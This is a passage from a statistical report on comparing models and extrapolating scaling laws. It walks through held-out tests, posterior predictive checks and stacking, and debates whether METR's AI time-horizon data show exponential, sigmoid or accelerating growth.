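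Fitting the later formula is also difficult. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the third of the three Chinchilla methods but could not recover the published law. Li and colleagues refitted the formula to 245 data points that Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted from a published graph. Starting the search at the published parameter values gave almost exactly the published law, but searching from 4,500 starting points gave one that fitted better.

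### Choosing a formula by its extrapolations

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued for choosing scaling laws by how well they extrapolate. Their main example is an image classifier whose error rate falls as it trains on more images. They fitted a power law with a floor to results from up to 500 million training images. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 overlapped closely in that range. An exponent of −0.24 fitted these results best, but −0.40 best predicted the results from one to two billion images. Halving the part of the error that more data can remove takes 18 times as many images at an exponent of −0.24 and 5.7 times as many at −0.40.

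The example shows that a close fit can leave an exponent very uncertain, but it doesn't show that −0.40 is right. Once researchers use the results from one to two billion images to choose the exponent, those results are no longer held out, so testing −0.40 would require larger training runs. In their main experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted each formula to the first half of the range and scored it on the second, so they tested extrapolation by at most a factor of two.

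Their own proposal was an S-shaped curve that starts at the error rate of random guessing and approaches a power law as data increase. It extrapolated best on more than 70% of 72 image tasks, against three versions of the power law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, then added another rival, a power law whose exponent changes at one or more points. With a single break it is

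y = a + bx^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

On a logarithmic plot of y − a, the slope is about −c₀ well below the break at x = d and about −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. The parameter f determines how gradually the slope changes. The table shows the number of tasks on which each formula extrapolated best, calculated from the percentages that Caballero and colleagues published.

| Formula | Image tasks (72) | Language tasks (20) |
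|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | 2 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 1 |
| Power law that levels off differently | 7 | 2 |
| S-shaped curve | 10 | 0 |
| Broken power law | 50 | 15 |

The S-shaped curve won most image tasks until the comparison included a better rival, and then it won 14% of them on the same data. As with likelihood ratios, the winner on held-out data depends on which rivals are included. A count of wins also doesn't show how large they were. In one image task, the broken power law's typical error was 0.7%, compared with 3% for the S-shaped curve and 13% for the plain power law. In another, the broken power law's error was 20% and the plain power law's was 14%.

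The broken power law has six parameters with one break, and with enough breaks it can match almost any smooth curve. By Roberts and Pashler's argument, its close fit is therefore weak evidence for it. Its held-out results are better evidence because its flexibility did not guarantee them.

### Recent tests on benchmark performance

Evaluators care more about what an AI system can do than about its loss. Researchers call a system's scores on benchmark tasks its downstream performance, and recent studies reach different conclusions about how predictable those scores are.

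*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them (39%), performance was linear in a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring the loss could also reverse a conclusion. Systems trained on one collection of web text, RedPajama, seemed to improve faster on a question-answering task than systems trained on another, C4, when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that two projects both used. On one, a test of common-sense knowledge, performance rose and fell in one project but followed a clean scaling law in the other.

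The 39% is the share of tasks that a particular formula describes, not a success rate for forecasts. Some of the other 28 tasks follow an S-shaped curve, which a different formula might predict. Lourie and colleagues add that better methods may overcome the problems they found, and that in one case a trend seemed absent only because the systems covered too narrow a range of losses.

Studies that score forecasts directly are more encouraging, at least for short extrapolations. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits formulas to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicts the accuracy of systems that used up to 6.7 times more. A power law and a broken power law both had average errors below three percentage points. The power law did slightly better and was generally more robust when the researchers moved the boundary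 between fitting and testing, although the broken power law did better in some cases. The fits leave out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so they don't show whether anyone could have predicted when a system would start to improve.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how far such forecasts can reach. It repeatedly fits only the systems trained with less compute and predicts the one trained with the most. For the chance of passing in one attempt, or in at least one of 100, forecasts were useful if the largest system in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Relative errors then settled at around 10%. For the chance of passing at least once in 10,000 attempts, that system needed at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute, and the errors were much larger.

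No formula has consistently won these comparisons. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fits several formulas to 400 training runs and uses them to predict seven held-out runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times more compute. Its new formula predicts as well as one that other researchers had designed for that dataset, and both do substantially better than the Chinchilla formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extrapolate accuracy curves instead of using a fixed formula. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws, and it also worked on families of AI systems absent from its training data.

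Forecasts across time face a further problem because training methods change. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high systems with a given amount of compute can score on six benchmarks. They fitted a curve near the top of earlier systems' scores and checked whether the intended share of later systems fell below it. On four benchmarks, the share was off by less than two percentage points. In mathematics, the curve kept moving up as newer systems scored higher with the same compute. Holding out systems at random from all years would have put later systems in the data used to fit the curve, which could have hidden this change.

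Most work on scaling laws includes less testing than this. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which fitted a quantified law, and found that most did not report validating it in any meaningful way. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50. Researchers also did not agree on how far beyond the data a law stays accurate.

### Small samples and changes beyond the data

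Critics of held-out prediction point out that its scores are noisy. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) reports that even the standard error can be misleading when there are few observations, when the models make similar predictions, or when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for. Similar predictions are a problem in the 60 tasks. The logistic curve beats the three separate rates by 1.45 with a standard error of 0.43, but their predictions are so close that the difference comes mainly from a handful of surprising results, so the small standard error may be misleading.

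More data would reduce the noise, and an evaluator can report the standard error with a warning, but more data is hard to get for a trend over release dates. The three invented systems from the first section had horizons of 10, 20 and 80 minutes in successive years. An exponential trend through the first two predicts 40 minutes for the third, half the actual value. This single test can't show whether growth had sped up or the third system was unusually good. With a dozen systems, holding out the last three would still give only three tests, and anything unusual about those years would affect all three.

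The other objection is that a model can predict well throughout the observed range and have the wrong shape beyond it. Caballero and colleagues trained small systems to add four-digit numbers and found that performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. Their broken power law extrapolated this curve accurately only when the fit included systems trained on at least 720 examples, well past the break. Before the break, a plain power law would have fitted well and passed a test on held-out systems from the same range.

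A more flexible formula doesn't solve this, because data from before a break contain very little information about where the break will come. Zhao and Ren explain that sums of several power laws are nearly indistinguishable over a narrow range, so small errors in the data can produce large errors in extrapolation. Their own method had a held-out error of 5.9% on one set of language systems and 10.2% on a version of the same set trained on text with duplicates removed. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises most scaling-law methods for giving a single best curve, when a distribution over curves would show how uncertain the extrapolation is. Such a distribution can include possible breaks, but the probability of a break beyond the data then depends largely on the prior.

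Held-out tests can still rule models out. If a formula fails to predict systems with five times the compute of the systems it was fitted to, developers have little reason to trust it at a hundred times. Developers can run that test whenever they can afford another training run. An evaluator who extrapolates time horizons by release date has to wait for new AI systems, or fit each rival trend only to systems released before some past date and check its forecasts against later ones.

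## The view that ranking candidates is not enough

Likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and held-out scores rank candidate models against each other, so the top-ranked model can still be a bad one. Some statisticians and psychologists therefore argue that an analyst must also check whether that model fits the data.

### A clear winner that describes the data badly

Of two more models of the 60 tasks, model C predicts success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on short, medium and long tasks, and model D predicts 0.5 for all three. The results are about 190 times as probable under C as under D. Since neither model has a parameter to fit, the Bayes factor and the leave-one-out comparison give the same ratio. On Kass and Raftery's scale, this is very strong evidence.

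C is still a poor description of the results. It predicts 12 successes on the 20 short tasks, and the system had 18. If C were true, the chance of 18 or more would be 0.4%, and the chance of three or fewer successes on the long tasks would be 1.6%. C ranks first only because D fits even worse, with a 0.02% chance of 18 or more short successes. Model A would be favored over C by about 1,400 to 1, but an evaluator who had considered only C and D could not learn this from the ratio between them. That evaluator might report a 40% success rate on long tasks for a system that solved 15% of them.

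### Posterior predictive checks

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) makes the best-known case for a separate check. Gelman and Shalizi write that all models in use in social science are false, and that a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any of them. When every candidate is false, Bayesian updating moves probability towards the one closest to the truth, as measured by likelihood. That candidate can still give badly wrong values for the quantities researchers care about.

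Their remedy is to ask whether the fitted model could have produced data like the real data. A posterior predictive check tests this by simulation. Suppose an evaluator thinks the system has one unknown success rate on all 60 tasks, and starts with a uniform prior. After 32 successes, the posterior distribution puts 95% of its weight on rates between about 41% and 65%. The evaluator chooses a feature of the data that the model might get wrong, such as how many more short tasks than long tasks the system solved, which is 15 in the real results. The computer draws a rate from the posterior, simulates 60 results at that rate and calculates the same difference. It repeats this many times, and the evaluator checks where 15 falls among the simulated values.

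Nearly all the simulated differences lie between −6 and 6. Fewer than one in a million reach 15, and this proportion is the posterior predictive p-value. C has no parameters to draw, so the computer simulates datasets from it directly. About one in 7,000 of these datasets has a difference of 15 or more, compared with 79% of those simulated under A.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to p-values because a graph also shows how the model fails. In one of Gelman's projects, on redrawing electoral districts in American states, the researchers first assumed that redrawing shifted the bias between the parties by a constant amount. A plot showed that bias before an election predicted bias afterwards much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. The researchers had no rival model in mind until they saw this plot. They then let the slope differ between the two groups of states, and found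 that the main effect of redrawing was to reduce bias towards either party.

This report has already described two checks of this kind. Clauset and colleagues tested each power law against simulated datasets before comparing it with rivals, and Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared-slope logistic model predicted too few unanimous results. Gelman and Shalizi exempt Vuong's test from their criticism of model comparison. The test determines only which model is closer to the truth and allows both to be wrong, but it cannot show whether the closer model is close enough.

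### Choosing the feature to check

A check can detect only faults that affect the quantity being checked. If the evaluator had checked the total number of successes instead, about half the simulated datasets would have had 32 or more, and the constant-rate model would have passed. It would have passed with almost any total, because fitting the rate makes the model match the total.

For this reason, some statisticians complain that posterior predictive checks reject false models too rarely. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, replies that the p-value is the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the real data, and asks whether the goal is to reject models at a fixed rate or to explore how they fail. That is a reasonable defence for an analyst looking for faults, but a reader who sees only that a model passed needs to know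 more. Gelman and Shalizi agree that a pass counts in a model's favour only if a false model would probably have failed.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, argues against checking a model without a rival. He simulated 50 points from a curve with a few outliers and fitted a straight line. His measure of curvature compared the two end points with the two middle ones and gave a p-value of 0.116, so the check did not reject the line. He then fitted a larger model that included a quadratic term and allowed for outliers. The 95% interval for the quadratic coefficient ran from 0.20 to 0.26, well above the value of zero that a straight line would have. His measure used only four of the 50 points, and a better one might have detected the curve. But analysts can keep trying measures until they get the answer they want, so he advises them to turn a suspected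 fault into an explicit larger model and estimate it.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, concede that they have no settled way to decide when a discrepancy matters or what to do about it. They also accept the statistician Stephen Senn's point that a model chosen after several rounds of checking does not have the statistical properties of one chosen in advance. An evaluator who keeps adding terms until the checks pass therefore needs fresh tasks for the final test. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, share the criticism of relying on model probabilities alone but, according to the rejoinder, would still keep them as a measure of relative support.

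### Navarro and Evans on formal selection

The psychologist Danielle Navarro thinks that formal model comparison can replace the scientific question with an easier statistical one. In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea* (2019), she gives an example from her own work. She and a colleague collected ratings of how similar nine items looked, each a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. The best statistical criterion they knew selected a four-dimensional map of the items, with two dimensions for colour and two for shape.

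When they used this map to model how people sort the same items into categories, the models did very badly. People attended to features such as "circle or not a circle", which no single dimension of the map represented. The sorting task needed a six-dimensional map, with one dimension for each colour and shape. Holding out some of the similarity ratings would not have exposed the problem, because the four-dimensional map described those ratings well. Navarro points out that statisticians usually test predictions on new data from the same process, while scientists want theories that carry over to different experiments.

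In a later project, she and her colleagues largely ignored the overall fit. They listed patterns of higher and lower responses that any theory should explain, and showed that their model reproduced these patterns under most parameter values. This approach can be too lenient for AI evaluation. In the 60 tasks, the obvious pattern is that success falls with length. C reproduces that pattern, but its predicted success rate on short tasks is off by 30 percentage points.

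Evans (2020) defends quantitative comparison in *What factors are most important in finding the best model*. He agrees that predictions about new situations are useful for deciding which experiments to run, but thinks the best explanation is the one that best predicts all the relevant data, old and new. Quantitative methods weigh every pattern together, whereas someone looking at graphs sees only the patterns those graphs display.

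His example concerns two theories of how people make quick decisions, the diffusion model and the urgency-gating model. In plots of average response times and of accuracy over time, both appeared to do well, with urgency gating slightly ahead. But the diffusion model was clearly better at matching the full distributions of responses and response times. Most earlier studies of these or similar models had looked only at average response times and accuracy over time.

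Navarro and Evans also disagree about incidental assumptions, which a researcher makes only to turn a theory into equations. Navarro suspects that many formal comparisons are really between these assumptions. Evans replies that a model can fit anything if researchers may swap such assumptions whenever it fails. He would treat each version as a separate rival, so a model with a logistic success curve and one with a Cauchy curve would be two models, and the successes of one would not count in favor of the other.

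Evans makes the stronger case about how to choose from a list, and he concedes that graphs are the easiest way to see what a model gets wrong. But his method would rank C above D based on all 60 results. Someone has to notice that C fails on the short tasks before anyone has a reason to add A to the list.

### Whether the theory could plausibly have failed

Roberts and Pashler asked whether plausible results would have contradicted a theory. In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) argues that measuring a model's flexibility does not answer this question. Flexibility shows whether a bad fit was possible, but a strong test requires that a bad fit was plausible. He asks researchers to specify a "data prior", which describes how plausible each outcome is before they take the results into account.

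Model A predicts 16 to 20 successes on the short tasks. If evaluators thought all 21 possible counts equally plausible before the test, A had a 76% chance of failing it. If experience with similar systems had instead convinced them that the success rate was between 80% and 100%, with every rate in that range equally plausible, A's chance of failing would have been only 10%. The 18 successes are much more impressive in the first case, but any measure of A's flexibility would be the same in both cases because A's predictions are the same.

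The data prior is a judgement, and evaluators may disagree about it as they do about priors for Bayes factors. If they write it down before the evaluation, they at least cannot decide afterwards that a failure had been likely.

### Options when nobody believes any candidate

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, use standard names for three situations. A problem is M-closed if the true model is among the candidates, M-complete if the analyst has a true model in mind but uses simpler ones for convenience, and M-open if the true model is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down. Most AI evaluation is presumably M-open.

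One option is to add candidates. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger model that contains the existing ones as special cases, and Yao and colleagues also consider this ideal where practical. C and D are both special cases of a model with rates of 0.5 + g, 0.5 and 0.5 − g, where g is 0.1 for C and 0 for D. Fitting g to the results gives 0.375, so the rates become 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125. The results are about 1,600 times as probable under these rates as under C.

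An analyst can also combine the candidates' predictions, either by Bayesian averaging, as Kass and Raftery did for the Irish students, or by stacking, which chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best score on held-out data. With the log score, the analyst takes a weighted average of the models' leave-one-out probabilities for each result, using non-negative weights that add up to 1, and chooses the weights that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these averages.

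The two methods can give similar answers in a small sample and very different ones in a large sample. The table applies them to A and B, assuming equal prior odds and the same success rates in each length group as in the 60 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Likelihood ratio, A to B | Weight on A, averaging | Weight on A, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.15 | 53% | 58% |
| 600 | 4.2 | 81% | 58% |
| 6,000 | 1.7 million | over 99.999% | 58% |

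Averaging assumes that one of the models is true, so it puts more and more weight on a single model. Yao and colleagues note that, when none is true, the weight eventually goes to the closest model. Stacking keeps both models because their mixture predicts better than either alone. The mixture's rates are 0.88, 0.54 and 0.14, close to the observed 0.90, 0.55 and 0.15.

Neither averaging nor stacking can correct the forecast when every model on the list errs in the same direction. With C and D, averaging gives C a weight of 99.5% and stacking gives it 100%, so the combined forecast for short tasks is still about 0.6.

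Combining models is also risky beyond the observed range. For tasks of 2,000 minutes, the stacked forecast is about 8.5% if B levels off and 0.08% if B has a constant risk per minute. The evaluator can't use the 60 results to distinguish the two versions of B, so the forecast depends on which one the evaluator happened to include. In such cases, the range across the models, here from practically zero to 20%, is more informative than one weighted figure.

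### Large samples reject every model

The main objection to absolute checks is that no model is exactly true, so a test with a large enough sample will reject any model. The statistician Joseph Berkson complained in 1938 that, with about 200,000 observations, a chi-squared test would reject a normal curve for any real quantity. He argued that we learn nothing from a test whose result we know in advance.

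Gelman and Shalizi reply that they check a model to learn how it fails, since they already know it is false. A more formal answer is to measure how large a sample it takes for a test to reject the model. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, examined the blood pressures of 1,239 women. The data followed a normal curve closely except in the tails, yet a standard test rejected normality with a p-value of 0.0016. When they drew smaller samples from the same data, the test rejected normality 13% of the time with 100 women and half the time with 315. Lindsay and Liu call the sample size of 315 the model credibility index.

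If the system's true success rates were exactly 0.90, 0.55 and 0.15, a chi-squared test would reject C half the time with about 25 tasks and A half the time with roughly 450. A large evaluation would reject both models, but the index would still show that A describes the system much better. But an evaluator with only 60 results could not estimate A's index. Lindsay and Liu warn that the estimate is quite uncertain unless the full sample is more than about ten times the size of the index.

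The index also depends on the test. For blood pressure, it was 315 with one test and 220 with another. When Lindsay and Liu rounded the heights in a separate dataset of women's heights to whole centimetres, a test that had not rejected normality before now rejected it strongly, so a rejection may reflect only how the data were recorded.

*The Adequate Bootstrap* (2016) uses a similar idea to widen a model's intervals, basing them on samples small enough that a test would not reject the model. An evaluator with 6,000 results who wanted to keep using A would then report intervals about as wide as those from a few hundred results.

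Another answer is to separate the evidence that a model is wrong from the size of the error. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) uses one standard for whether chance could explain a misfit and another for whether the misfit would noticeably affect later inferences. It also warns that passing the first test is not evidence for the model.

The acceptable error depends on the claim. If the true rates are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.15, A is never wrong by more than five percentage points, which is accurate enough to show that success falls steeply with task length. But if the long tasks were cyberattacks and someone ran the system on 1,000 of them, A would predict 100 successes, but about 150 would succeed.

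## Is the growth of AI time horizons exponential?

METR describes the growth of time horizons as exponential. Other analysts have fitted its data with curves that level off, accelerate, or reach infinity on a particular date. Most of them work from the same published results, so they disagree largely about method, specifically whether to measure a curve's errors in minutes or on a logarithmic scale, and which AI systems to include.

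### METR's case for an exponential trend

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, and its R² was at least 0.96 in every version of the data and method they used. They also tried a straight line fitted to the horizon in minutes and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, but both fit poorly. With only 12 leading systems and little variation left to explain, they expected curves with more parameters to fit noise and forecast worse.

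They declined to fit a double exponential, log h = a + b·exp(c(date + d)), under which the doubling time keeps shrinking. When c is small, this curve is practically an exponential, so its best fit could not be noticeably worse than METR's line. A small sample is a good reason to distrust the double exponential's forecasts, but it is not evidence that growth is steady.

They also considered a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling is γ, a logistic curve at height h lies below the exponential it started from by a fraction h/γ. A curve with a ceiling of 18 hours would be only 10% below its exponential when it reached 110 minutes, the horizon of OpenAI's o3, and 50% below when it reached nine hours. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would therefore fit about as well as an exponential. METR's page tracking new systems goes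 too far in calling a logistic curve a poor fit on the grounds that growth has shown no sign of slowing. METR makes a stronger objection when it adds that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

No physical process grows exponentially forever, which suggests that time horizons will eventually reach a ceiling. But Kwa and colleagues note that an AI system able to do whatever human experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such a system, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

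Even if growth is exponential, its rate depends on which systems and tasks the analyst includes. Kwa and colleagues report several doubling times. The last column below is calculated from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and the 6.5 doublings needed to reach 167 hours, a month of work.

| Systems and tasks | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, all tasks | 207 days | December 2028 |
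| 2023–2025, without the shortest tasks | 172 days | May 2028 |
| 2024, all tasks | 143 days | November 2027 |
| 2024, without the shortest tasks | about 3 months | about the end of 2026 |

METR's own forecast of mid-2029 is later than the date in the first row because o3 lies above the long-run trend line. Kwa and colleagues found that chance would not easily explain how far above the line o3 was (p = 0.006). But they had only seven leading systems from 2024 and 2025, and left it to future work to test whether the slope had changed.

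### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Suppose an early AI system has a time horizon of 2 minutes and a later one 200 minutes. Two invented curves, P and Q, predict these horizons as follows.

| | Early system | Later system | Mean squared error, in minutes | Mean squared error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated horizon | 2 minutes | 200 minutes | | |
| Curve P | 2 minutes | 150 minutes | 1,250 | 0.09 |
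| Curve Q | 8 minutes | 190 minutes | 68 | 2.0 |

Q's mean squared error is 18 times smaller than P's when measured in minutes, but 23 times larger when measured in doublings. Q is off by a factor of four for the early system, which is two doublings but only six minutes. P's error of 50 minutes for the later system is less than half a doubling.

Minimising squared errors in minutes makes sense if every system's estimate is uncertain by about the same number of minutes, which is not true of time horizons. The sample of tasks alone often makes METR's estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, which is a second or two for GPT-2 and an hour or more for o3. A score in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few systems, whose horizons are the least certain in minutes.

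A logarithmic scale gives each system roughly equal influence, which suits errors of this kind better. It also gives GPT-2 and GPT-3 considerable influence over a forecast for 2028. An analyst who doubts that those systems are relevant can leave them out, which is more transparent than reducing their influence by scoring in minutes.

In an online exchange in 2025, an analyst mixed the two scales when comparing a hyperbola with an exponential. The analyst claimed that the hyperbola h = A/(t₁ − t)^q, with h becoming infinite at a date t₁ in the near future, fitted METR's data better. The analyst had fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves and the exponential by minimising squared errors in their logarithms, but then scored both curves on the horizons themselves. The hyperbola with q = 2 had a total error of 0.21, against 1.29 for the exponential.

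A reader noticed the difference and refitted the exponential the same way as the hyperbola. The exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. When the reader fitted both curves to the logarithms, the exponential again fitted better, by a wide margin. The original writer agreed and corrected the post. The reader also found that a double exponential and an S-shaped curve fitted about as well as the exponential, although the double exponential implies much faster future growth and the S-shaped curve much slower growth.

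### The sigmoid with a turning point in June 2025

The best-known case for a plateau has a similar problem. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid, another name for the logistic curve:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes begins to slow, came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

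Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. The sigmoid's error is 12 times smaller than the exponential's, but this difference in fitting could account for most or all of its advantage. In the exchange about the hyperbola, refitting the exponential in the original units also reduced its error by a factor of 12. That dataset ended a few months earlier, so the effect on these 15 systems could be different.

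Another of their results shows how little this score reveals about a curve's shape. Ge and colleagues also built a model that separates a system's basic ability from its reasoning, meaning its trained ability to work through a problem step by step before answering. The horizon is

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)),

where b is basic ability, r is reasoning ability, and the r term applies only to systems trained to reason. With exponential curves for both b and r, the mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. Yet the model turns into METR's exponential as γ₂ approaches zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. It could do worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the individual passes and failures, then scored it on METR's horizons in minutes.

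The paper acknowledges most of this. It calls the comparison unfair because the loss functions differ, and notes that its models have more parameters and that every curve was scored on the data used to fit it. It presents a plateau as a plausible alternative and considers continued exponential growth plausible too. The abstract is less cautious, stating that the data do not support exponential growth. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The results support only the cautious version. That version is still a useful reply to METR's statement that growth shows no sign of slowing, because a curve that has already passed its inflection point can come close to all the recent systems.

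Ge and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a plateau. If several technologies each follow an S-curve and their effects multiply, total progress can look exponential until the last technology levels off. They prove this for a simplified case with evenly spaced S-curves. If there are two technologies in this case, the exponential growth rate halves when the first levels off and falls to about zero when the second does. The growth rate never rises in this case, but METR's doubling times shortened after 2023, which means growth sped up. The fitted model with a reasoning term avoids this conflict because the term starts with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and can temporarily speed up growth.

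### Checking the forecasts against later systems

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the published figures limit how high the ceiling can be. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 systems means a total squared error of 411, so the curve cannot miss any single system by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5 came out two months after the June inflection point and had a horizon of about 137 minutes. The curve was therefore no higher than 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and lower in June, so the ceiling is below 5.3 hours. If the curve passed close to both o3 and GPT-5, the ceiling is around four hours.

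Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the newest system in the fit. METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to a comment on the online post *How to game the METR plot*. METR published that estimate about seven weeks before Ge and colleagues posted their paper, but their 15 systems do not include Opus 4.5. The estimate is above the curve's probable ceiling, but it is weak evidence on its own because its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

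Later estimates are much further from the sigmoid. METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added to its tracking page in May. Both estimates use a larger task suite than the one used to fit the sigmoid, and changing the suite can shift every horizon. But the change would have to have more than doubled Opus 4.6's horizon to reconcile it with the sigmoid.

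METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new suite has relatively few tasks the latest systems cannot do, and METR warns on its tracking page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The exact figure for Mythos Preview therefore deserves little weight, but the sigmoid's ceiling is far below 16 hours.

The same check also counts against METR's original trend. If horizons had doubled every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, they would have reached about five hours by February 2026, less than half of METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Reaching 12 hours in those roughly ten months would require a doubling time of about 110 days. The new suite may explain part of the difference, but an analyst who uses Opus 4.6 to dismiss the sigmoid must also count it as evidence against a constant doubling time since 2019.

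The version of Ge and colleagues' model with separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning puts the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off, so only systems released after that can test the predicted plateau.

The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also tests the sigmoid against the next system to come out. It points out that the United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends mostly continued. For a trend whose causes nobody understands, the essay recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's law: a trend that has lasted n years has an even chance of lasting another n. If the AI trend began seven years ago, the rule gives a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that it ends within the next two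 years.

That figure depends on what counts as the same trend. If the growth rate changed in early 2024, the current trend was about two years old when the essay appeared, and the same rule gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. The rule also doesn't predict whether growth would then slow down or speed up.

### Four shapes fitted to passes and failures

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* scores its models on passes and failures, so it doesn't have to choose between minutes and logarithms. It fits one joint model to all of them, in which each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans, but also varies between tasks of the same length. Ability follows one of four curves over release dates, and a straight line corresponds to exponential growth in horizons.

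| Curve for ability | Parameters | Month-long horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The four models' ELPD scores, from leave-one-out cross-validation, are within about six points of each other. But the forecasts for a month-long horizon differ by ten months, even among the curves that reach it. The forecasts for 125 years of work, which the forecasting group AI Futures has used as a threshold for automated coding, differ by two and a half years. The intervals should all be wider, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

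A six-point difference can still be a tie because an error in one system's estimated ability affects the predictions for all its tasks. The results therefore contain less information about the trend than the same number of independent results would. If the results were independent and the two models were fixed, a difference of six would mean a likelihood ratio of about 400.

A more basic limitation is that leave-one-out cross-validation keeps a system's other results in the fit, so it does not test forecasts for new systems. The tie shows that these curves fit past results about equally well, but not whether one would have forecast better.

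A METR researcher replied that data going back to GPT-2 would probably favour the straight line or a power law that accelerates slightly. After the analyst added the older systems, the four scores moved even closer, to within about three points, but none of the smooth curves captured a visible kink in the data well. In a reply to the analysis, Korenblit added a line with one bend. The bend fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times steeper. Stacking gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line the rest, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

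The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at an unknown date. The data barely changed the prior distribution for that date. If the writer who proposed the hyperbola had reported a distribution for the date instead of a single best fit, readers might have seen that it came mostly from the choice of formula.

### One trend line or two

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds a similar acceleration in a different measure. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI system. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index has risen 90% faster since April 2024, and METR's time horizons have grown 40% faster since October 2024. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI puts the rise in the index at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after it. The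 earlier rate depends partly on index values from before 2023, which Epoch AI advises treating with caution.

A single straight line is a special case of two joined lines, which have two more parameters, the change in slope and its date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used BIC to decide whether a trend needed a breakpoint. With 15 systems, two lines have a better BIC than one if they reduce the sum of squared residuals by at least 30%. That threshold may be too lenient, because the software searches for the breakpoint date that best fits the data.

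Epoch AI used more than BIC to compare eight candidate models, which it fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The candidates included a single line, a line with an optional breakpoint, a quadratic and a hyperbola. Another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI fitted every candidate to the logarithm of the horizon, so all their errors were on the same scale.

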